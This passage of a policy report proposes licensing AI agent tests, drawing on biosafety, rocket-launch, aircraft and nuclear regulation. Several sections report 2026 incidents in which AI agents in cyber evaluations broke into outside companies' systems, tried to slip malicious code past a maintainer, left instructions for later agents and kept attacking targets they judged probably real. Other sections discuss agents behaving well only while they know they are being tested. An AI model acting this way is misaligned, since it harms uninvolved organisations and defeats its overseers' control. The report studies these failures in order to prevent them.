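Revenue gives a rough idea of how many customers a developer has, but these organisations were not exposed as customers. Neither revenue nor compute would have revealed weaknesses that developers share. Irregular, an outside firm that provided test environments to separate developers, said that their disclosures traced back to the same fault in one evaluation scenario.

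Grading a test by its planned exposure is also too optimistic. Anthropic's tests would have counted as sealed on any application form. A safer rule would grade a test as if the seal had failed, and lower the grade only after an independent check of the seal. Those checks can be risky too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research systems and reach the live internet. The October practices advise using AI for such attempts only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

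### How the EU grades work with modified organisms

The European Union grades laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms by risk. Class 1 covers work with no or negligible risk, and classes 2, 3 and 4 cover low, moderate and high risk. Biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework* explains that the amount of paperwork depends on the class, and that some well-understood organisms can be exempt altogether.

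Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), a laboratory notifies the authority of its premises once. It can then begin new class 1 work without further notice, but it must keep a record of each risk assessment and show it to the authority on request. For class 2, the laboratory notifies the authority of each new use, and can start immediately if the premises have already completed the process for class 2 or a higher class. Class 3 and class 4 work needs the authority's written consent before it begins. If it is unclear which class applies, the laboratory must take the stricter precautions unless it has enough evidence to satisfy the authority that weaker ones will do.

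This would suit AI evaluations, because a developer could register its test facility once and then run thousands of low-risk evaluations, keeping records that an inspector could open after an incident. The rule for unclear cases matters even more for AI than for microbes. Assessors of a modified microbe start from the harmful properties of the organisms it came from, which microbiologists may have studied for a century. An AI developer can start only from the previous model, and the next one may behave quite differently.

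Separate rules apply once an organism leaves containment. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a deliberate release as an intentional introduction into the environment without specific measures to limit contact with people and nature. A plant breeder must get written consent before growing a modified crop in an open field, even on a small research plot. The authority's silence does not count as consent, though it does under the EU's rules for testing high-risk AI.

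The directive's preamble also sets out the "step by step" principle. Researchers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. A crop, for example, goes from the greenhouse to a fenced plot and then to larger fields. An organism intended for release must have been tested satisfactorily in the field, in ecosystems it could affect, before anyone considers it for sale.

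Applied to AI, the definition of deliberate release would separate two kinds of event that newspapers tend to report together. Anthropic intended its evaluations to be contained, but the containment failed. An organisation in that position needs somebody to check its containment. An organisation that knowingly gives an agent open internet access has chosen a release and needs permission, even if it calls the exercise a test and ends it the same afternoon.

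### How the US controls pathogens that stay in the laboratory

American rules on dangerous pathogens apply strict controls much earlier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose list of controlled agents includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before possessing anything on the list, even if the material will never leave the building. The registration applies to a particular site, and the laboratory must apply for an amendment before changing the agents it holds or its work with them. The FBI checks the people who will have access.

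Some experiments need separate federal approval as well as registration, however good the laboratory's containment is. One example is making a listed germ resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease harder to control. The programme also exempts small amounts of some toxins. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the find and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

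Possession is regulated because one theft or accident could release something that spreads by itself. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, pose a similar risk because a thief can copy them without limit. A test in which an agent could reach its own weights might therefore need a licence even if no outsider was meant to come near the test. Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recur across the safety-critical industries they surveyed. They recommend that AI companies set tiers of internal access according to need, possibly with security clearance for the highest.

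The weakness of the American approach is that it depends on a list. Inspectors can find out whether a freezer contains anthrax, but there is no comparable list of dangerous AI models, and a model's developer may not know what it can do. An authority would instead have to list combinations of capabilities and access, such as an agent with strong hacking skills and access to model weights.

The US has also come close to creating a forbidden grade for biological research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was ready. CFG compares such research with building a dangerous model to study how to make models safer. But the suspension worked through federal grants, so a similar measure would not reach most of the work of AI companies, which mostly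 spend their own money.

### What happened in the UK institute's tests

AISI ran its July tests to compare a new simulated network with an older one. Between 25 and 28 July, seven models made 122 attempts at the challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks, to see the most the models could do.

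The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. These included the attempt to slip malicious code past a project's maintainer, as well as public messages and instructions that one agent left and later agents found and used. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert humans rather than on any technical barrier.

About 8% of all runs included unsanctioned actions, but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 was in 43 runs, and nine of those included unsanctioned actions, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol was in 35, of which one did. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, had none. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent measurements. The numbers are too small for a precise comparison, but an authority that had licensed "cyber tests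 at AISI" as a single activity would have treated very different risks as the same.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and said it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A licence that included the step-by-step principle would have required AISI to revisit it, because results from an older model would not have counted as evidence about Mythos 5.

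The test could also have been realistic with less exposure. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Monitoring was also weak. AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, through general monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test. Once alerted, staff stopped every run within an hour.

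Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, a Spanish-language report, presents the argument that testing in a closed environment can hide a system's capabilities, while testing in an open one exposes people to risks they never agreed to. It suggests starting with simulated networks, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and allowing access to outside systems only in exceptional cases.

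Testers are increasingly expected to justify giving models internet access. In October, an open letter whose 499 signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for models with hacking capabilities to be offline by default, InfoCom reported. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. AISI says it will have to actively justify internet access each time. Live internet access is therefore a natural point for an authority to start requiring a licence to test models that can attack software.

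### Whether a government tester needs a licence too

There is a case for making AISI apply for permission, even though it tests models to protect the public. Having a government institute run the test did not make the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive any safer. Thresholds based on compute or revenue would never cover AISI, because it trained none of the models and has no sales.

The best argument for an exemption is that a government tester may have only a short time with a model before its release, so a slow licensing process could mean that the model reaches the public with less testing. An authority could avoid this delay by licensing a programme of tests in advance, with agreed network limits and live monitoring, and requiring a new application only when the tester wanted to go beyond those terms. Sealed tests could still be exempt or require only notification, as they would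 for a company.

Someone other than the tester would have to grant the licence. American pathogen controls offer a precedent. The CDC's own laboratories must register, and the agriculture department leads their inspections so that the CDC does not inspect itself. AISI's new rule on internet access is an improvement, but the institute still decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

### Agents that may be impossible to test safely

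Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and four co-authors, including Bengio, argued in *Science* in 2024 that some agents should not be built, even for testing. They were concerned about long-term planning agents, algorithms designed to choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Suppose a developer wants to know whether such an agent would escape human control if it could. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity, it might escape. A fake opportunity is safe, but the test works only while the agent believes the opportunity is real. If the agent recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until someone deploys it.

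In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that tricking agents in this way could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that saw through the trick. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published by Cohen's research centre, CHAI, the *Science* article concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers knew how to verify that such an agent was safe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also warns that a real-world test of whether an agent could cause a catastrophe might cause one.

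The usual reply is that without the test, nobody learns about the danger. AISI described the behaviour in July as exactly what it exists to uncover, and without those runs the public might have learned about it from a released product. This reply is convincing when the model already exists, because the developer's staff may be using it and someone could steal it, and leaving it untested removes neither danger.

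The argument is less convincing against Cohen's actual proposal, which is not to build the agent at all, because an agent that nobody has built poses no unknown danger. But the proposal has its own measurement problem, because someone has to predict whether the next model will cross the threshold. Cohen would use proxies for capability. If the proxy is as crude as training compute, a ban could stop harmless projects and still miss a dangerous one.

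AISI's later research is relevant to both sides. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers.

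The simulation therefore reproduced the worrying behaviour without putting anyone at risk, which weakens the case for testing today's models on the open internet. It does not answer Cohen's argument, though, because an agent that behaves well in a simulation may be safe or may have recognised the test. An attack in a simulation is strong evidence that the agent is unsafe, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it that way even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. A sealed test thus gives an authority better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

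Several proposals include something like a forbidden grade. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets a capability boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* would put hard limits on agency where the risk is to society as a whole. There is no established way to measure either boundary. Until there is, it is easier to defend a narrow definition that forbids a test only if a failure could do severe and permanent harm and no known containment would reliably prevent that harm. A developer could still apply to study the same model in a setting that did contain it.

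The agent's design could also affect whether a test needs a licence. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens, so affecting the world outside would not increase that reward. He accepts that this design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

### Grading the five stages

The table lists grades for the invented company's tests of its software-maintenance agent. The grades apply when the agent's normal safeguards are on and the agent can't reach its own weights. Any of the tests would be forbidden if it met the narrow definition above.

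| Stage | Possible harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Exposure | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Damage to copies, which the company can reset | Nobody, if the seal holds | Exempt, with records | Licensed if testers switch off safeguards to measure hacking skills |
| 2. Internal use with logged tools | Faulty changes to the company's code, mostly recoverable from backups | Staff, and people who rely on the company | Notified | Licensed if the agent can reach model weights or helps to build its successor |
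| 3. Filtered internet access | Changes to other people's systems, which the company may be unable to reverse | Site owners, and strangers if the filter fails | Licensed | Notified if the "websites" are copies that the company hosts itself |
| 4. 500 outside users | Outages, which users can usually repair, and data leaks, which they can't | Users who agreed, and their customers, who did not | Licensed | Notified if the agent only suggests fixes and users install them |
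| 5. General release | The same harms on a much larger scale | The public | Licensed | Notified if the release is a minor update that adds no capability or access |

A more exposed test doesn't always need stricter treatment. Suppose the company expects the agent to install 50 faulty updates during the trial with 500 users. Each takes an hour to reverse and costs $200, so the expected loss is $10,000. The company also plans a sealed test in which the agent can reach a copy of its own weights. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a copy gets out and $50 million in damage if one does, so the expected loss is $5,000. Judged by expected loss, the trial looks twice as bad as the sealed test.

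The authority should still be stricter with the sealed test. The company has seen many faulty updates and can predict them fairly well, but its weights have never escaped, so both of its figures for the sealed test are guesses. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and the company could not discover the mistake from its records beforehand. In the trial, the company can also pause after ten bad updates, repair the damage and fix the agent, whereas it could not undo even one leak because other people would already have copies of the weights.

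## How much risk a test may carry, and how the applicant shows it

A licensing authority has to decide how much risk it will accept, and applicants have to know what evidence will satisfy it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a numerical risk limit for commercial rocket launches in the United States. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent number for an AI agent precisely enough to be useful, so an AI developer would have to find another way to show that its test is safe.

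### The limits for a rocket launch

Part 450 of the FAA's space regulations limits a launch's expected casualties, the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure if repeated many times. The limit for the public as a whole is 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty per 10,000 launches (eCFR, *Safety Requirements*). The company must count the risk from falling debris, toxic gas and distant effects of a blast, and it may not launch if the total exceeds the limit.

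In addition, no individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty. The limits are looser for people who work at neighbouring launch operations (2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person), presumably because they know about the risk and have some choice about being there.

Another rule requires the company to calculate, for each foreseeable kind of failure, how many casualties to expect outside the controlled area if that failure happens, however unlikely it is. If the expected number is above 0.001, the company must be able to abort the flight or show a record of reliability that the FAA accepts. The FAA's guide *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes one way to do this calculation and lets companies propose another that is equally safe.

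These limits have not changed during recent reforms. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) moved all launch and re-entry licensing to Part 450, which replaced four older rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) lists five changes the agency proposed in October, and AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* summarises three more it proposed in November. The eight proposals mostly concern paperwork, methods of analysis and the rules for aborting a flight, and on these accounts none would change the 1 in 10,000 or the 1 in 1,000,000 limit. The only final rule in the November package made minor technical corrections. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that comments on the November proposals are due on 9 December and that the FAA plans a major overhaul for 2027.

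### One launch through the calculation

In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the area in which debris would kill or seriously injure a person. For an actual launch, the company repeats the multiplication for each kind of failure and each place where debris could land, then adds the results.

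Suppose a rocket has a 0.1 chance of failing over a thinly populated plain. The casualty area is 0.001 km², or about four tennis courts, and there is one person per square kilometre. The expected number of casualties is 0.1 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit, so the launch may go ahead. If the density doubles to two people per square kilometre, the expected number doubles to 2 in 10,000 and the rocket may not launch. The company could then halve the chance of failure, fly over emptier land, or clear people out of the area for the day.

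Doubling the density doesn't change each person's risk, which depends on how widely the debris could scatter. If it could land anywhere in an area of 1,000 km², each resident's risk is 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. If it could land only within 50 km², each resident's risk is 2 in a million. That exceeds the individual limit even though, at the original density, the collective figure is still 1 in 10,000. A company therefore can't pass by concentrating the risk on a few households.

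The limits apply to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. The US transport department expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each carried the maximum risk allowed, the FAA would be accepting about one casualty a year. A limit for each run would work much worse for AI evaluations. If each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, the expected number of harmful runs would have been about 14. This is another reason for an AI licence to cover a whole programme of tests, with a limit on the total risk.

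### How the FAA sets the insurance

A launch company must also show that it could pay for the damage. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the FAA calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it can reasonably expect the launch to cause. It disregards third-party losses with a probability below 1 in 10 million and government property losses with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

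Suppose the FAA identifies three possible accidents to third parties. One would cost $2 million and has a probability of 1 in 10,000, another would cost $80 million at 1 in a million, and the worst would cost $3 billion at 1 in 50 million. The worst accident's probability is below the cut-off, so the company has to insure itself for $80 million. The FAA can't require more than $500 million of third-party cover, or more than insurers will sell at a reasonable price. Above the required amount, the US government can pay covered claims of up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989.

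The launch rules would need at least two changes to work for AI tests. They cover injury and damage to tangible property, but Anthropic's models took passwords and got into a database. A company whose customer records have leaked may have no damaged property to claim for. The cut-off is a bigger problem, because an authority can't find the loss with a 1 in 10 million probability if it doesn't know the probabilities to within a factor of a thousand. It could instead require a fixed amount of cover for each grade of test, which would be crude, but the developer could at least buy the policy.

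Insurance also doesn't make a test safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US nuclear power, where the law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but an accident can do more damage than the cap covers.

### The same calculation for an AI test

Suppose the invented company plans 1,000 runs for stage 3, in which the agent has filtered internet access. It could estimate the expected number of outside organisations harmed, rather than casualties, by multiplying the number of runs by the chance of a harmful action in each run and by the average number of organisations each such action harms.

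| Guess | Chance of a harmful action per run | Organisations harmed each time | Expected number harmed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 1 in 23,500 | 3 | 0.13 |
| High | 1 in 12 | 15 | 1,250 |

The high guess is more than a million times the low one, though none of the inputs is absurd. The low guess assumes that the gateway works and the agent behaves. The chance in the middle row is the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's July review. The high guess combines the rate of unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests with the 15 systems that Anthropic's malicious package reached. It is deliberately pessimistic, since the institute found no harm from its runs and the company would presumably stop the test long before the thousandth run. A regulator could defend using the high guess to refuse the licence, just as an applicant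 could defend using the low one to seek it.

The guesses differ so much partly because there is no good record of AI failures. A company with a new rocket must base its estimate on how earlier vehicles performed that other companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. There were 329 commercial launches worldwide in 2025 alone, and Part 450 defines what counts as a failure. AI developers have no shared definition of failure. Anthropic counted break-ins and the institute counted unsanctioned actions, using different models, instructions and network settings. Neither set of tests used a gateway like the invented company's.

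Agents can also fail together. For example, 1,000 copies of an agent running behind the same faulty gateway are all exposed at once. This doesn't change the expected number of victims, but it can make harm rarer and larger. An expected 0.1 victims could be a 1 in 10 chance of harming one organisation, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a thousand at once. Anthropic's average of 1 in 23,500 is misleading for the same reason. Its incidents all occurred in one partner's test environment, so the risk was probably much higher than average in the environments with the fault and much lower elsewhere, and an applicant can infer very little about its own environment from the average.

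The possible harm has no obvious upper limit either. Rocket debris has limited energy and stops doing damage soon after it lands, but malicious software can keep spreading, and stolen passwords can open systems that nobody included in the calculation. The table also treats every organisation as equal, although a day's outage does far more harm at a hospital than at a florist. If the company added a column for severity, the range would be even wider.

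Finally, an agent may behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident in simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that concerned the company. In every case, the model had first stated that its environment was simulated. The measured rates could be too high if the models would hold back on a real network, or too low for the reason that worries Cohen. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and a licensing authority should be too.

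More test runs would narrow some of these guesses but would not settle how much harm a single escape could do. An authority can make more progress by copying a different part of the launch rules. Part 450 lets a company rely on physical containment. The company can assume that the rocket will fail, but it must show that the rocket doesn't have enough energy for its hazards to reach beyond a marked area and that the area is clear of the public. In October the FAA proposed simplifying this route by basing hazard areas on the vehicle's maximum energy.

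A test with no working connection to the outside is the closest AI equivalent. It reduces the number of organisations the agent can harm, however the agent behaves. This protection depends on the isolation holding, but an engineer can check that more easily than the agent's intentions.

### What a safety case does instead

In a safety case, the applicant makes a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, without having to reduce everything to one number. Belfield suggests that a safety case for a large training run would cover the expected capabilities and risks, information security, and plans for testing. A case for an agent test would need much more detail on the network and the people watching it.

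For stage 3, the company's main claim could be that the agent will do no serious or lasting harm to anyone outside the company. To support this, the company might claim that the agent can reach only the 40 websites on its list, that the owners of those sites have agreed and can restore them from backups, and that a person on duty can stop every run within five minutes. The evidence would be a connection test for the first claim, signed agreements and a rehearsed recovery for the second, and a timed drill for the third.

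A safety case is more useful than a single estimate because the authority can reject one part of it. If the drill took 40 minutes, the company could add staff and repeat it. Numbers are still useful, since an inspector can check "five minutes" and "40 websites". The disadvantage is that an applicant can't tell in advance exactly how good its argument has to be. A launch company can calculate for itself whether it is below the limit, whereas two reviewers may disagree about the same safety case. An authority could reduce the problem by publishing minimum standards for the parts it can measure, such as the time needed to stop a test.

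The applicant writes the case, so someone else has to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance, the first of which is the best of current practice. The second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

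An authority that licensed tests today would have to take some of what a developer told it on trust. It should prefer evidence that its own inspectors can reproduce. An inspector can plug a laptop into the test network and check whether the laptop can reach the internet, but confirming that the developer had handed over all the unfavourable results from training would be much harder.

How the reviewer is paid also matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A licensing authority could choose the reviewer itself and charge the applicant for the review.

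### How a safety case can mislead

Anthropic's July incidents show how easily a well-organized safety case could rest on a false statement. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the machines were online. If they had written a safety case beforehand, it would probably have stated that "the environment has no internet access" and cited the partner's specification as evidence. A reviewer who read only the documents would have had no reason to object.

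Two claims can also depend on the same piece of equipment. The invented company might say that its gateway blocks unapproved websites, and that staff will notice any attempt to reach one because the gateway records it. If traffic goes around the gateway, both protections fail, so the safety case has counted one barrier as two. A reviewer can look for this by assuming that each piece of equipment in turn has failed and crossing out every claim that depends on it.

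People may also avoid looking for bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A company that wants its licence soon has a similar reason not to order another test. Part 450 partly addresses this by requiring a company's risk analysis to agree with the results of earlier accidents and tests, or be more cautious. An AI authority could likewise return any application that didn't explain why its test would avoid the failures of 2026.

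A case may become wrong within a month because somebody has updated the model or changed a network setting. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The same should apply to a licence. If the invented company's licence assumes a particular model version and 40 websites, adding another website should suspend permission for the affected runs until somebody has checked the change.

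### What an application would contain

The table shows what the company might submit for stage 3, and how the authority could check it.

| Part of the application | What the company submits | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the test | Model version, tools, 40 websites, 1,000 runs and an end date | Compares it with what is installed |
| Worst case | What the agent could do if the gateway failed on the first day | Looks for harm that nobody could undo |
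| Proof of containment | Results of connection tests on the actual machines | Repeats some of them |
| Monitoring and stopping | Staff on duty, reasons to stop and a timed drill | Holds an unannounced drill |
| Responsible people | A test director and a safety officer, by name | Confirms that both have the authority they need |
| Contractors | Who builds, checks and watches each part | Compares the contracts with the application |
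| Financial cover | Insurance that includes data loss and recovery costs | Checks that it pays out even if a contractor was at fault |
| Safety case | Claims, evidence, assumptions and what would void them | Sends it to an independent reviewer |

The company has to prove containment on the machines that will run the test, after the last change to their settings and before the agent starts. An engineer who didn't build the network can run a simple, harmless program on each machine that tries to connect to the outside. If anything other than the 40 approved sites responds, the test does not start. The company should repeat the check whenever the settings change and at the start of each session. The check costs little compared with an evaluation of a frontier model, and it would have been well worth doing before the runs that Anthropic later had to investigate.

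The check can show that nobody has left a connection open, but not that a skilled agent will be unable to make one. An application to test an agent with strong hacking skills should therefore include a second barrier that would still work if the first failed. An instruction to stay inside the test doesn't count as a barrier. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one of the models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but another recognised that its target was probably real and carried on.

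The two named people come from Part 450, which requires a launch company to appoint a mission director and a safety official. The mission director is responsible for safe conduct and gives the final approval to proceed. The safety official has direct access to the director and may examine every part of the operation, and the director must make sure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. Both work for the company, so appointing them does not replace the authority's own decision. But it does give a junior engineer who finds an open connection at midnight someone to call who is responsible for dealing with it.

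The application should also say which changes the company may make without asking again. Over the past five years, the FAA received 17 applications for new licences and 179 requests to modify existing ones (The Vanguard USA, *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing*, 2026). Six modifications to one licence took 10,747 hours of agency time, an average of nearly 1,800 hours each. Developers change AI agents far more often than engineers redesign rockets, so an authority that reviewed every change would soon have little time for other work. The invented company could remove tools or websites freely, but it would need approval to add them or to install a more capable model.

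### Who answers for the contractor

The 2026 incidents also show why an application should settle who is responsible for each part of a test. All three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

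On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had also got into an outside service during testing. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the companies affected by the shared fault, and said it told all four in late July. Pardesi and Dey report that in the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI's agent got out by itself rather than through a configuration error.

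The companies described the fault in different ways. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, which suggests that both had a part in it. Meta attributed the error to Irregular. Irregular called it an "evaluation-environment issue", which doesn't identify who was at fault. All three descriptions could be honest, but the owner of a damaged system would not know which company to ask for compensation.

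Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure. That is the right attitude, but the promise came after the break-ins and binds nobody else. A week later, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, because its investigation was still going on (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A licence could have required Irregular to tell the authority.

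The simplest rule would make the licence holder answerable to outsiders for the whole test, including its contractors' mistakes. The developer chooses the model, the contractor and the date, and it can refuse to start. There is a precedent in nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that operators can be liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A developer also shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying that nobody else in the industry checked their contractors' networks. The same paper describes an American case from 1932 over a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

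That rule alone would put too little pressure on the contractor. Irregular worked for several developers, and if each had checked only its own tests, they could have spent weeks finding the same fault separately. A contractor that supplies test environments should also have duties. It should test the connections before handing an environment over, and certify the result. If it finds a fault, it should warn the authority and every client that uses the same design. The developer should then repeat the connection test instead of relying on the certificate, because the two checks are useful only if they are separate.

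Heavier duties could drive outside evaluators away, leaving developers to test their own models. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice, while ensuring that victims are still compensated. The launch rules offer a way to do both. A launch company's insurance must also cover its contractors, and the insurer has to pay valid claims even if the company or a contractor broke the policy's conditions. The participants must also sign agreements about claims against one another, normally at least 30 days before the launch. Under a similar rule for AI, the owner of a damaged server could claim on the developer's policy without first proving whether the developer or the evaluator had left the connection open.

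## Dividing a test into stages and deciding when to move on

A licence for staged tests must specify where each stage ends and what has to happen before the next one begins. Test pilots, nuclear engineers and drug researchers have worked out ways to do this. Their methods differ mainly in who agrees to the next stage and how long the wait is before it starts.

### Experimental aircraft

In the United States, a company that wants to fly a new design applies to the FAA for an experimental certificate. For a research aircraft, the company has to state the purpose of the experiment, the number of flights or hours it expects to need, and the area it will fly over. The FAA then attaches operating limitations to the certificate, and the pilot must follow them.

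The limitations control how many people are exposed to danger. The pilot must stay inside an assigned test area until the flights have shown that the aircraft is controllable at its normal speeds and in its planned manoeuvres, and has no hazardous characteristics. Federal rules confine flight tests to open water or thinly populated land with light air traffic. During this phase, only people essential to the flight may be on board. The pilot may take passengers later, but must tell them that the aircraft is experimental and generally can't charge them.

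The builder of a home-built aircraft usually has to fly it for 25 or 40 hours in the test area, depending on the engine and propeller, or complete an accepted plan of test tasks. The pilot or owner then writes in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and safe, and may leave the area without an official's approval. Test pilots have a strong reason to judge this honestly because they will be on board. Most of the people an escaped AI agent could harm are strangers to the engineers who started it, so an AI developer's own signature is weaker evidence of safety.

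A professional test team takes much smaller steps within the FAA's limits. It starts with slow runs along the ground, moves on to faster ones and a gentle first flight, then raises the speed and the load on the wings a little at a time. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the air flowing past and can break a wing within seconds. At each new speed, the crew shakes the structure and uses sensors to measure the damping, which is how quickly the shaking dies away. Suppose the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 3% at 340. No flutter has occurred, but the damping has fallen by one point and then by two. A further fall of three points would leave none at 360, so the team stops at 340 and finds out why the damping is falling.

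An AI developer needs a similar measurement that gets worse before anyone is hurt. The invented company could count how often its agent tries to reach a website outside its list. The gateway blocks these attempts, so they do no harm, but if they become more frequent with each new tool, the company shouldn't add another tool.

Test teams also have to plan for entering the next stage by accident. On 20 January 1974, the pilot Phil Oestricher was meant to take the F-16 fighter prototype on a fast run along the ground. The aircraft began rocking from side to side and scraped the runway. Oestricher decided it was safer to take off, and landed six minutes later, having made the first flight about two weeks early. He survived partly because a trained pilot was in an aircraft that was nearly ready to fly. Anthropic's sealed evaluations also entered a later stage by accident, but nobody was watching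 them live.

### Nuclear plants

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Condition 21 covers commissioning, the process of testing a new plant and bringing it into use. The operator must divide commissioning into stages where appropriate and document why each is safe. ONR can require the operator to get its consent before starting commissioning or moving from one stage to the next, which makes the boundary between stages a hold point.

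Engineers testing a new power reactor first test the pumps, pipes and valves cold and without fuel, then repeat the tests at operating temperature and pressure. They then load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power, and raise the power in steps, stopping at each level to compare the measurements with the predictions. Sizewell B, the newest nuclear power station operating in Britain, first supplied the grid in February 1995 and entered commercial operation that September.

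The most important hold points come just before steps that are hard to reverse. In a nuclear reactor, an engineer can easily replace a faulty part before the fuel is loaded, but radiation makes the same repair slow and dangerous once the reactor has run. For an AI agent, the equivalent steps are its first connection to other people's systems and its first access to its own weights. A regulator with few staff should focus on these steps, and could let the developer decide when to move from 20 simulated companies to 200.

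Condition 21 also requires the operator to appoint suitably qualified people to control, witness, record and assess the tests. The operator can't put the plant into normal operation until it has considered the test results and a safety case that accounts for any changes made along the way. Condition 22 applies similar staging to modifications and experiments on plants already running, and requires the operator to classify each modification or experiment by its significance for safety.

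The Chernobyl disaster began with a test that had not gone through such a process. In April 1986 the staff wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The planners treated the test as a mainly electrical matter and did not clear it with the reactor's designers. The plan called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, but the operators went ahead when they could hold only about 200. The reactor's design was a major cause of the explosion, but a rule against starting outside the planned conditions would have stopped the test that night.

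### First trials of a drug in people

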